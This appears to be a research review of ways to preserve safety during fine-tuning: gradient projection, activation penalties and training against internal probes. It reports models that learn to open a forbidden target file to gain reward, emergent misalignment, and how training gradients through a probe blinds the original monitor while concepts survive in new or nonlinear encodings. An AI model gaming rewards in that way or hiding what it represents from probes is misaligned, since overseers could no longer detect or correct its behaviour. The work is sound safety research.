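Without projection, y − ax² is about (c/2 − a)t², so the safety loss is about ½λ(c/2 − a)²t⁴. If a = c/2, the two effects cancel and the loss grows far more slowly, even though all three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition hold. So damage under the condition is not inevitable, contrary to what Springer and colleagues claim. Their proof subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so its lower bound is vacuous early in training. In an appendix that allows for rotation, they keep the quartic law only when the coupling is strong enough relative to the rotation. The two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly in a real network, but the example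 shows that the rate of damage depends on both.

Re-estimating the direction during the run reduces the damage in this model. With N evenly spaced estimates, y − ax² ends at about 1/N of its value under a single estimate, and the safety loss at about 1/N², so ten estimates reduce the loss about a hundredfold. However, each new Fisher estimate protects the model as it is at that moment, including any damage already done. Undoing that damage requires a pull back towards the original outputs, like the KL term in SafeGrad.

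Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to be safer using preference data, and projected each update away from two gradients that represented helpfulness and truthfulness. They tested how often to re-estimate these gradients. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, IFEval tests instruction following, and StrongReject tests resistance to harmful requests. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Subspace | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
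|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.33 | 64.33 | 44.83 |
| Safety training, no projection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 63.60 |
| Never re-estimated | 1.50 | 60.81 | 65.07 |
| Re-estimated every 10 steps | 2.91 | 61.92 | 65.04 |
| Re-estimated every 5 steps | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.64 |
| Re-estimated every 2 steps | 3.49 | 59.89 | 80.59 |

On SimpleQA, the original subspace protected the model no better than no projection, while frequent re-estimation fully preserved its performance. Rotation would produce this result, but IFEval doesn't follow the same pattern, and on the general-knowledge test MMLU the version that never re-estimated did best. Noise could also explain the SimpleQA result, because each estimate uses a small random batch of data and re-estimating prevents one noisy batch from determining the subspace for the whole run.

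Computing the extra gradients makes training take longer. In a related setting with ordinary supervised training, Sun and colleagues re-estimated every 30 steps, and the run took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes.

### When the subspace is incomplete

A projection can also protect the wrong directions, or too few of them. Sun and colleagues found that the SimpleQA score was 1.94 when they protected only the helpfulness gradient and 3.17 when they protected only the truthfulness gradient, though the latter did less for helpfulness. Protecting both gave the best balance. Each gradient mainly protected the ability it came from, so a safety subspace estimated from weapons requests, for example, might not preserve refusals of fraud requests.

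*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying case. The researchers took three guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model, and fine-tuned them on 2,000 harmless instructions. To track safety, they measured how far activations moved within a 32-dimensional subspace chosen to separate harmful from harmless prompts. On a test of only 20 harmful prompts, one model, WildGuard, went from refusing seven (35%) to refusing one (5%). Yet its activations moved less within the subspace than those of the other two models, and they separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than before. Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had disrupted how the model used this information to reach a decision. The subspace was in the activations rather than the weights, but protecting it would still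 have allowed refusals to fall.

### When the optimizer rescales the update

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with large gradients therefore take relatively smaller steps. If the projection comes first, this rescaling can undo it.

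The update (1, −1) is perpendicular to the protected direction (1, 1). Suppose the second weight's recent gradients have been twice as large as the first's. Adam then halves the second weight's step relative to the first, and the update becomes (1, −0.5). This moves the model by 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, along the protected direction. If this happens at every step, the safety loss grows with the square of time, which is faster than quartic growth early in training.

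*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) notes the same problem for a constraint on model size. It bounds the leakage by a quantity proportional to how unevenly Adam scales the updates to different weights, so uniform scaling would cause none. With AdamW, leakage also comes from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and from the running average, which can carry over movement from before the subspace was last re-estimated.

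Methods commonly project the gradient before passing it to the optimizer. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) feeds the projected gradient into Adam's running averages. Yi and colleagues write SafeGrad's update as a plain gradient step but train with AdamW, so the weights may still move along the direction the projection removed.

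In *UP-MOPD*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to imitate two teachers, one medical and one general. At each of 1,391 steps, they calculated whether the raw gradient would raise the loss for either teacher, and whether AdamW's actual update would. AdamW changed the result at 9.99% of steps. In most of these cases, the gradient would have raised a loss but the update would not. At 23 steps (1.65%), the update would have raised a loss but the gradient would not.

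That figure probably understates the problem for projected gradients. The check required only that neither loss rise, and an update can meet that condition with some margin. A gradient projected onto the boundary has no margin, so even slightly uneven scaling will usually push it to one side. For a Fisher subspace around a safe model, movement in either direction does damage.

The remedy is to project the optimizer's update. Zhu and colleagues let AdamW compute an update, check its effect on each teacher's loss, and make the smallest correction that prevents a first-order increase. Their model averaged 60.03 across eight benchmarks. Projecting the gradient before AdamW gave 59.00, slightly below the 59.13 from training without any projection. The benchmarks test ability rather than safety, and the differences are small, but the results suggest that it matters whether projection comes before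 or after the optimizer. GuardSpace avoids the problem by building its projector into the model, so the projector still applies after any change the optimizer makes to B and A.

### What the experiments on alignment collapse measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They first estimated the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe replies, after compressing the gradients with a random projection. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires. But if each reply contributes one gradient, the estimated matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, regardless of the model. The steep decline among the leading eigenvalues is informative, but this method can't show that the true matrix has few sensitive directions.

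They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from the compressed weight changes. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the quadratic estimate of the safety loss. A separate language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, gave the following results.

| Dataset | Harmfulness, Qwen | Harmfulness, Llama | Overlap score |
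|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.24 | 1.11 | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | Low |
| Random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | Low |
| School maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | Low |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | Not clearly separate from low group |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | High |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | High |
| Explicitly harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 | High |

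The score separates the three overtly bad datasets from the three ordinary ones. It works less well for Alpaca Top 100, a set of harmless-looking instructions that earlier researchers selected because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. Springer and colleagues attribute this to noise from the random projection or to the diversity of the instructions. The score also works less well for the maths problems, which did nearly as much damage on Qwen as risky financial advice despite a much lower overlap score.

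The score had no clear relationship with harmfulness under LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions in the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix less relevant, or that the score misses second-order effects.

The paper did not measure curvature coupling, the most distinctive part of the theory, because the calculation was considered too computationally demanding. A high overlap score shows that a model moved in sensitive directions, but this could happen either because the path bent toward them or because the gradient overlapped with them from the first step. Comparisons between finished models also don't show whether safety loss grew with the fourth power of time.

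### Whether safety has directions of its own

Projection is most attractive if safe behaviour depends on directions that other abilities don't need. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They first identified the leading directions of the weight change from alignment training. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. The leading directions generally retained more of the gain in maths than random ones did, but they also retained more of the harm.

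In a second experiment, 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was maths. Removing the leading directions from the finished update reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, while maths performance fell faster. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared updates from safety training, harmful training and useful training, and found that the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair. They conclude that these directions matter for learning in general and that defences based on subspaces face a fundamental limit.

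The experiments are strong evidence against one way of choosing the subspace, but weaker evidence against projection during training, because Ponkshe and colleagues edited the update only after training finished. A model that trains under a projection can learn maths through the remaining directions. The redundancy that makes this possible could also let it learn to comply with harmful requests.

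Results with other subspaces suggest that safety and ability overlap only partially. SafeGrad and GuardSpace both lowered harmful scores with little or no loss of accuracy. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues raised SimpleQA from 0.79 to 3.61 by protecting general abilities during safety training, while StrongReject fell only from 90.48 to 87.37. But a refusal would interfere with little of what is needed to classify film reviews or solve school maths problems. A task such as detailed chemistry tutoring would be a harder test, because useful and dangerous answers draw on much of the same knowledge.

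### Curvature-aware methods

Springer and colleagues call for defences that track the sensitive subspace and limit the training path's acceleration into it. They also propose estimating the coupling γ before training as a warning sign. The computation may be less of an obstacle than they suggest, because calculating Hg doesn't require the whole matrix H. One can compute the gradient at the current weights and again after a small move of size h along g, then divide the difference by h. A reliable basis for the sensitive subspace may be harder to obtain, and a measurement before training is weak evidence of coupling later in the run.

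Hossain and colleagues' own defence for guard models penalises changes in activations within the 32-dimensional safety subspace. It weights some directions more than others and updates the weights every 50 steps. Granite Guardian refused 85% of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning, none after harmless fine-tuning without the penalty, and 75% after fine-tuning with it. They call the defence curvature-aware, but its weights are average squared activations along each direction. These measure the size of the activations rather than how strongly the model's output depends on them, so we can learn little from the recovery about whether curvature information helps. The 32 directions also stay fixed throughout training, so the penalty can't adapt if the safety subspace rotates.

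## Penalising one direction in a model's activations

Developers rarely know which weights a behaviour depends on, but they can often find a direction for it in the activations, so penalising that direction during training is an attractive alternative to constraining weights. Fel and colleagues, of the interpretability company Goodfire, studied what such a penalty does to the concept it targets. If the task still rewards the concept, the model may encode it along a new direction, stop encoding it, or keep it in a form that linear probes can't detect.

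### Removing a concept or ignoring it

A model can represent a concept without using it. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent each applicant's gender but give the same score to a man and a woman with the same CV. Penalties differ in whether they discourage representing the concept or using it. Let c be the component of an activation along the concept direction, and let g be the rate at which the model's output changes as c changes.

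- An activation penalty measures c², so it discourages the model from representing the concept.
- A Gradient penalty measures g², so it discourages later layers from using the concept.
- A Gradient × Input penalty measures (gc)², which is small if either factor is small.

Projection removes c from the activation before later layers receive it. This has the same effect as an activation penalty of unlimited strength, so it is convenient to analyse.

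### Why a removed concept comes back

In a simple example, a network has two linear layers. The first computes z = Wx from an input x, and the second computes a prediction ŷ = wᵀz. One of the input features, b, is unwanted. After training, a developer finds the direction in z that encodes b and inserts a projection P that removes that direction, so the prediction becomes ŷ = wᵀPWx. Training then continues with P fixed.

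Let δ = ŷ − y be the error on an example, with a loss of ½δ². By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is the average of δ(Pw)xᵀ. W_b, the column of W that encodes b, therefore changes at the rate

dW_b/dt = −(Pw) E[δb],

where E[δb] is the average of δ times b over the data. This is the central part of Proposition 1 in Fel and colleagues.

The vector Pw has no component along the removed direction, so the old encoding of b gets no gradient and doesn't change. A new encoding grows along Pw, the direction the output layer already uses to read the other features.

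The speed depends on E[δb]. Before the projection it is zero, because a fully trained linear model has no remaining error that correlates with b. Suppose b has variance 1, is independent of the other features, and has coefficient β in the best linear predictor. When the projection removes b's contribution from the prediction, E[δb] becomes −β. W_b then starts to grow at the rate βPw, and b's coefficient in the prediction starts to grow at β‖Pw‖². If b doesn't help with the task, β is zero and b's contribution doesn't grow back.

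For example, suppose the inputs are a useful feature a and the unwanted feature b, both with variance 1, and the target is a + b. Before the projection, one hidden unit carries a, another carries b, and the output adds them. The projection removes the second unit, so the model predicts only a. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next three steps of gradient descent raise the coefficient of b to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.28. The coefficient eventually returns to 1, and the first hidden unit then carries about 0.84(a + b). Removing that unit as well would remove the useful feature along with the unwanted one.

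The mechanism is the same as in the two-weight model, where training used u₂ because the penalty covered only u₁. Here the unmeasured directions are in the activations.

Language models have more ways to rebuild a concept because they are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a shared vector. The gradient pushes every block below the projection to write the concept back along directions that later layers read. The projection applies at only one point in the network, so blocks above it can also write to the removed direction.

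Rebuilding takes time, and stopping training early may avoid some of it if b correlates with useful features. In that case, performance recovers quickly at first because the model relies on both b and those features, and further training slowly shifts weight back to b. In an idealised version with a correlation of 0.95, stopping between these phases recovers about 98% of the lost performance while b has only 53% of its original coefficient. With no correlation, the same recovery would bring b back to 86% of its original coefficient.

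### The Waterbirds experiment

Waterbirds is a standard test of whether an image classifier relies on the background. Its images combine photographs of landbirds and waterbirds with scenes of land or water. In the version that Fel and colleagues built, every landbird in the 2,066 training images is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a classifier can predict the training labels from either the bird or the background. The test set shows 256 birds on both backgrounds, and the main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

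The classifier used a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, and a small readout that turned its activations into a label. The researchers estimated the background direction as a difference of means, using 64 pairs of images that each showed the same bird on both backgrounds. These pairs need no bird labels, but they contain information that the training set lacks, so the gains below come from the penalty and the extra images together.

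When the whole encoder was trainable, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% without a penalty. Penalties on the readout's use of the background, applied at the encoder's final layer, raised it to between 93% and 97.7%. The researchers also used AUROC to test whether the original background direction could still detect the background. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

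| Encoder and layer | Method | Worst-group accuracy | AUROC of the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Penalties on use | Above 94% | Unchanged |
| Frozen | Projection and other erasure methods | Similar | Near chance |
| Trainable, final layer | Penalties on use | 93–97.7% | Near 1 to near chance, depending on the penalty |
| Trainable, block 9 | Penalties on use | 85.9–93.8% | 0.98–1.0 |
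| Trainable, block 9 | Projection and other erasure methods | Lower than with penalties | Near chance |

With a frozen encoder, training can change only the readout. The encoder still represents the background as it did before, and the readout learns to ignore it. Freezing the layers below a penalty therefore rules out re-encoding, but it also prevents those layers from learning anything useful about the new task.

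### Which direction to penalise

A penalty can miss a concept from the start if it uses the wrong direction. Suppose the first entry of an activation is b + n, where b is the concept and n is unrelated noise, and the second entry is n. The best linear probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). The concept appears only in the first entry, so the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept points along (1, 0). Projecting out the probe's direction leaves both entries equal to n + b/2, which still contains the concept, whereas projecting out the difference of means leaves only noise.

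The choice of direction matters in practice. With a frozen DINOv2, a Gradient × Input penalty along the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% when the penalty used the direction of a logistic probe, a common kind of linear classifier. In a small simulated network, projecting out a least-squares probe's direction didn't lower accuracy, and a new linear probe could still recover the unwanted feature perfectly. The projection had removed so little of the concept that training had nothing to get round.

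Penalising one direction may also not be enough. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays in which every affected patient had a chest drain and no healthy patient did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without a penalty and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Penalising eight-dimensional subspaces worked better than penalising one direction, and some of these penalties matched or exceeded training on balanced data. Drains vary in side, position and angle, and other cues, such as text at the edge of the image, may have correlated with the diagnosis.

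### Re-encoding along a new direction

When the encoder was trained with a penalty on the original background direction, the current difference of means moved steadily away from that direction, whereas it barely moved without a penalty. The encoder had made the same information available along a direction the penalty didn't cover. The fixed penalty still improved worst-group accuracy.

One remedy is to re-estimate the direction during training. Fel and colleagues compared intervals of 50, 500 and 5,000 steps for a Gradient × Input penalty. After each new estimate, the strength of the background in the activations and the readout's use of it dropped sharply. With the longer intervals, both grew back before the next estimate. With the 50-step interval, re-estimation kept pace with the regrowth, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% and stayed there.

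No single interval between estimates suits every model, since the concept returns faster when the learning rate is higher or the concept is more useful for the task. Each new estimate also makes the model start rebuilding the concept, because the readout again loses information that would reduce the task loss.

### Erasure

Once re-estimating the penalised direction prevents a model from moving the concept to a new direction, the model can satisfy the penalty by no longer using the concept or by no longer representing it. Which of these happens depends partly on the form of the penalty.

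The Gradient × Input penalty, (gc)², has a derivative of 2g²c with respect to c, so it pushes the encoder to shrink the concept's component if the encoder can change c. The Gradient penalty, g², doesn't depend directly on c, so removing the concept does little to lower it, and the penalty acts mainly on the readout.

In the Waterbirds experiment, the Gradient penalty moved the average activations for the four combinations of bird and background but left them separate. Under Gradient × Input with re-estimation, the averages for the same kind of bird on land and on water merged. The researchers then scaled the part of the gradient that reached the encoder through c. When they set it to zero, the background remained as readable as it was without a penalty. When they scaled it above a critical level, the original direction abruptly stopped detecting the background. A developer who wants the model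 to ignore a concept but keep it detectable can therefore block that part of the gradient.

Erasure can be incomplete and can depend on the architecture. In one set of DINOv2 runs with Gradient × Input, the AUROC of new linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, still well above chance. In ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the same penalty left the background linearly readable throughout. The background direction moved and came to overlap with the direction that distinguishes the birds.

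Fel and colleagues count erasure as a form of circumvention because the original detector stops working. But if the concept really has gone, the penalty has removed what it measures. Even so, erasing the concept of harmfulness from a chat model's activations could make the model less safe, because it has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it.

### A nonlinear code

Some methods remove only information that a linear probe can detect. LEACE changes activations as little as possible while giving them the same mean for examples with and without a concept, so linear probes cannot detect it. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at block 9 of a trainable DINOv2. The original background direction then had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

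The means were equal, but the activations still varied in different ways on the two backgrounds. A simple case shows how this can carry a concept. ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a useful feature a and an unwanted feature b are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Then

ReLU(a + b) = ½(1 + a + b + ab).

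Linear erasure removes the b/2 term and leaves the product ab/2.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | After removing b/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

After erasure, the value averages 0.5 whether b is 1 or −1. But when b is −1 the value is always 0.5, and when b is 1 it is either 1.5 or −0.5. A linear probe does not detect b, while a probe that can measure distance from 0.5 identifies it every time.

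A later layer that also has access to a can recover b, because a × ab = b. Another ReLU does this directly, because ReLU(a + ab) = ½(1 + a + ab + b), which contains b as a linear term again. For features that take other values, the product becomes a term with the same sign as ab and the size of the smaller feature.

This code can exist before any training, as it did in Fel and colleagues' simulated networks, where a nonlinear probe could already read the unwanted feature after linear erasure. Some of the information at block 9 may therefore have been in nonlinear form from the start. Training with repeated erasure strengthens the code and leads later layers to use it.

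Earlier work on concept erasure ran into a similar problem. Adversarial removal trains an encoder against a classifier trained to detect an attribute. Another method, INLP, repeatedly fits a linear classifier and projects out the direction that classifier uses. Fel and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2020 in which nonlinear probes could still recover attributes after linear erasure. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023) proposed penalising the length of the vector that a linear classifier uses to detect the concept, and described the choice as purely heuristic. These studies mostly tested how much information a fixed representation retained, whereas here training can also keep changing the representation in response to the erasure.

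### When re-estimation backfires

To study that response, Fel and colleagues trained a small residual network with one ReLU block below a projection and another above it. They re-estimated the projection at different intervals and measured how well probes could predict the unwanted feature. The best possible accuracy on the task was 0.806, or 0.652 without the unwanted feature. The results come from a single random seed.

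Re-estimating the direction every 20 steps or less often gave the network time to rebuild a linear encoding of the unwanted feature, and a linear probe explained 90% to 93% of the feature's variance. Projecting out the newly estimated direction then cut accuracy to about 0.50, below what the network could have achieved without the unwanted feature. The new encoding shared a direction with useful features, as in the example with a + b, so the projection removed some of those as well.

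Re-estimating the direction every 10 steps or more often still left the network using the unwanted feature almost as well as before. A linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variance, which on its own would suggest the feature had been removed, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. Accuracy immediately after a fresh projection was still 0.80.

The difference arises because linear projections remove a linear encoding but leave the nonlinear code intact. The linear encoding starts to grow immediately, but the next projection removes it. The nonlinear code grows slowly, because it is useful only once the block above has learned to decode it, but it can build up over many intervals.

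The boundary between 10 and 20 steps isn't reliable. In a similar experiment with five seeds and an interval of 20 steps, the network rebuilt the feature linearly, then switched to a nonlinear code by about step 700. When the researchers removed the block above the projection, leaving only a linear output layer, the network couldn't use the code and its accuracy fell to chance. A nonlinear code is therefore most worrying when a penalty acts partway through a deep network, where later layers can decode it.

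So re-estimating the direction more often is a good remedy for re-encoding, but it can favour a form of encoding that the usual check misses. This risk may be lower for penalties on use than for projection. At block 9, where LEACE left a nonlinear code, penalties on use gave higher worst-group accuracy and left the background linearly readable.

### Five levels of monitoring

When a probe fails, the concept it detects may have moved, changed form or disappeared. Fel and colleagues distinguish these cases with five levels of monitoring, each allowing the detector to differ more from the original than the last.

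| Level | Detector | After re-encoding | With a nonlinear code | After erasure at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original linear probe | Weakens or fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Linear probe refitted at the same layer | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Nonlinear probe refitted at the same layer | Works | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Probe at another layer | Can work | Can work linearly once later layers decode it | Can work at earlier layers |
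| 5 | Separate model that reads the input or output | Can work | Can work | Can work |

Level 5 can detect the concept in the text or image, but it doesn't show whether the trained model represents it. The table describes clear-cut cases, but real results can fall between them. For example, the 0.84 after Gradient × Input indicates partial erasure. In Fel and colleagues' language-model runs, refitted linear probes still found the concept in most settings, so the nonlinear code may be uncommon there.

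A nonlinear probe's failure to detect a concept doesn't prove that the concept is absent either. The model could encode it through interactions among several features, or spread it over different layers or words, in a way that a particular probe might miss.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. Under the Gradient penalty, the original direction detected the background almost perfectly even though the classifier had largely stopped relying on it. The simulated network suggests a more direct test. If accuracy after a fresh erasure is higher than any model could achieve without the concept, the model must still be using the concept. In most applications nobody knows that limit, so developers have to test the behaviour itself, for instance by placing the same bird on both backgrounds.

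### Persona features in language models

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied the same idea to broad traits such as evil and sycophancy. It identified directions for these traits in two open language models and found that adding these directions to the activations brought out the corresponding behaviour. If emergent misalignment works through directions like these, penalising them might prevent it.

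In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested such a penalty on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. They selected features that changed when a model became misaligned, and kept those that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. During fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, they penalised the square of any movement of these features in the harmful direction, relative to a frozen copy of the original model, but did not penalise movement in the opposite direction.

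At one strength, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. The narrow task was to give bad answers in one subject, so the model still learned to do this but generalised it less to other subjects.

With longer fine-tuning, the misalignment returned even with the penalty in place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report evidence consistent with it returning through other features or layers. This fits the general prediction of Proposition 1, since the set of penalised features stayed fixed while the training data continued to reward behaviour related to them, although the proposition doesn't describe their network.

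Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a case in which a fixed projection worked. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a small persona subspace. When this subspace was projected out at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the share at 27.5%.

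But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in the fine-tuning data. Its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to zero, although a model fine-tuned on benign data under the same projection learned its task fully. The projection may have prevented the model from playing any reckless character, narrow or broad. That would be welcome to a developer whose data contains bad advice by accident, but the experiment doesn't show how to keep a narrow behaviour while preventing its spread.

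It is also unclear why the model didn't become misaligned in some other way, since the training data still rewarded bad advice. One possible reason is that the projection removed several directions at three layers, which left fewer alternatives. The result comes from one model, and because misalignment returned in BLOCK-EM, it is worth checking whether the result holds with longer training.

The projection's effect also seems to depend on where it is applied. Nadaf removed the same subspace from the weight gradients instead, so that the layers writing to the shared vector couldn't learn to write more strongly along that subspace. The share of misaligned answers was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. The two experiments trained different weights, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the result shows blocking updates along a direction doesn't stop a model from using it. The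 original weights can already write to that direction, and changes elsewhere can alter how strongly they do so.

A penalty on one direction can also protect a behaviour that developers want to keep. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) describes a fine-tuning penalty on changes in an activation's component along the refusal direction. A moderate penalty typically reduced both the drift of that direction and the associated safety risks without harming task performance. The drift was sharpest early in training. This kind of penalty could fail differently, because the component could stay the same while later layers stop using it, much as Hossain and colleagues concluded about WildGuard.

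## Training language models against an internal detector

A language model's activations depend partly on the text it has already written. A detector's score can therefore fall because the model writes something different, which is usually what the developer wants, or because the same text now produces different activations. Whether the score is used as a reward or as a loss largely determines which change training tends to produce.

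### Reward and loss

Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model and makes those with high rewards more likely. A developer can subtract a detector's score from the reward as a plain number, with no gradient passing through it, or add the score to the loss and let the gradient pass through the activations that produced it.

Fel and colleagues derive both effects from one expression. Let π(τ|x) be the probability that the model writes the response τ to the prompt x, let s be the detector's score for that response, and let ρ(s) be the resulting cost. With one score per response, the gradient of the expected cost ω is

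∇ω = E[ρ(s) ∇log π(τ|x)] + E[ρ′(s) ∇s],

where E averages over prompts and sampled responses. The first term changes how likely the model is to write each response, so gradient descent makes costly responses rarer. The second term changes the score of a response whose wording stays the same. A reward keeps only the first term. Letting gradients pass through the score brings in the second, which directly rewrites the activations that the detector reads.

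Suppose hacking a task gives a reward of 1, the model hacks with probability p, and the detector gives each hack a score of s. With a penalty of strength λ, the expected reward is p(1 − λs). If λ is 2 and s stays at 1, hacking reduces the expected reward, so training lowers p. If gradients also pass through s, training can lower s instead, and hacking increases the expected reward once s falls below 0.5. Lowering p loses task reward, but no term in the objective limits the fall in s, just as none limited u₂ in the two-weight example.

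Even when the score is used as a reward, every update to the weights also changes the model's activations. A developer can keep these changes from affecting the score by running a frozen model on the text and computing the score from its activations, so that the score depends only on the wording.

### Countdown and chess

Fel and colleagues compared these options by training Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The prompt gives only an interval containing the target. The exact number is in target.txt, a file the instructions forbid opening. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct first attempt earned the full reward, correct later attempts earned slightly less, and failures earned nothing.

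Without a penalty, the share of responses that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and the share that solved the puzzle without opening it fell to zero. Penalising a random direction in the activations made no difference. Penalising a direction associated with forbidden actions nearly eliminated file opening within about ten updates, and the share of puzzles solved without the file reached 0.96 to 0.98. This held whether the penalty score came from the model in training, with or without gradients through it, or from a separate frozen model.

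The researchers tested the original probe by running the same held-out responses through each trained model, so any change in the probe's output came from the activations rather than the text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions, for which chance is 0.5. When training passed gradients through the score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150. With the other versions of training, it was still 0.87 to 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the activations still linearly encoded whether an action was forbidden.

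The model trained with gradients had stopped opening the file, so the failing probe did no immediate harm. But if the behaviour had returned in later training, that probe would probably have missed it.

Countdown also made the behaviour unusually easy to give up. The target was always the lowest number in the interval, so a model that learned this pattern could earn the full reward without opening the file. The penalty only had to favour one of two strategies that earned the same reward, and many of the solutions that Fel and colleagues count as honest may have used the pattern. Even so, the penalty did better than discarding every response that opened the file, which worked in only one of three runs.

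The effects carried over to chess puzzles that none of the models had trained on. The puzzles came with a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% of the puzzles without it. After ordinary training on Countdown, these figures were 99% and 1%. The models trained with a penalty opened the file in at most 0.4% of episodes. They solved 48% to 60% of the puzzles without the file when the score came from their own activations, and 71% when it came from a frozen model.

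### Harmful requests

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), Libon and colleagues used probes as the only signal for making a model safer. They started with two chat models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. A probe gave each token of the model's answers a score z, positive for harmful text, and the loss was max(0, 1 + z). Gradients passed through the score, and a KL term limited changes on ordinary instructions.

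When the probe stayed fixed, the loss went to zero while harmfulness, which a separate model rated from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell much further, but the models rarely refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled. New linear probes still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 to 0.89 before training, and Libon and colleagues conclude that their method preserves monitoring.

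Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested the original probe. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the probe used for training was refitted. A new linear probe recovered an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. When the same probe supplied a reward instead, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. Libon and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds only for a developer who refits the probe.

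The next table compares the probe loss with a reward based on a difference of means in a frozen copy of the model. For each method, it shows the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts.

| Model and method | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
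| Mistral, probe loss | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, probe loss | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen reward | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The frozen reward made both models safer and kept the original probe working, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. On safe prompts not used to choose the versions, Mistral answered 67% after training with the frozen reward and 91% after training with the probe loss.

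These methods differed both in the detector they used and in how its signal entered training. A further test isolates the second difference. The researchers took a loss that affected the model only through its word probabilities and added the original probe's loss, with gradients through the activations. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each harmfulness result comes from a single random seed, but the pattern matches the Countdown results, which are averages over three seeds.

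Movement of the concept direction doesn't by itself explain the probe's loss of accuracy. Training through the probe rotated the difference of means by up to 62° on Mistral, but training with the frozen reward also rotated it by about 50°, and the original probe still worked. A probe can still separate two groups of activations after the line between their averages has rotated. Developers should therefore test the probe's accuracy as well as measure how far the direction has moved.

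### A low score without the behaviour it should indicate

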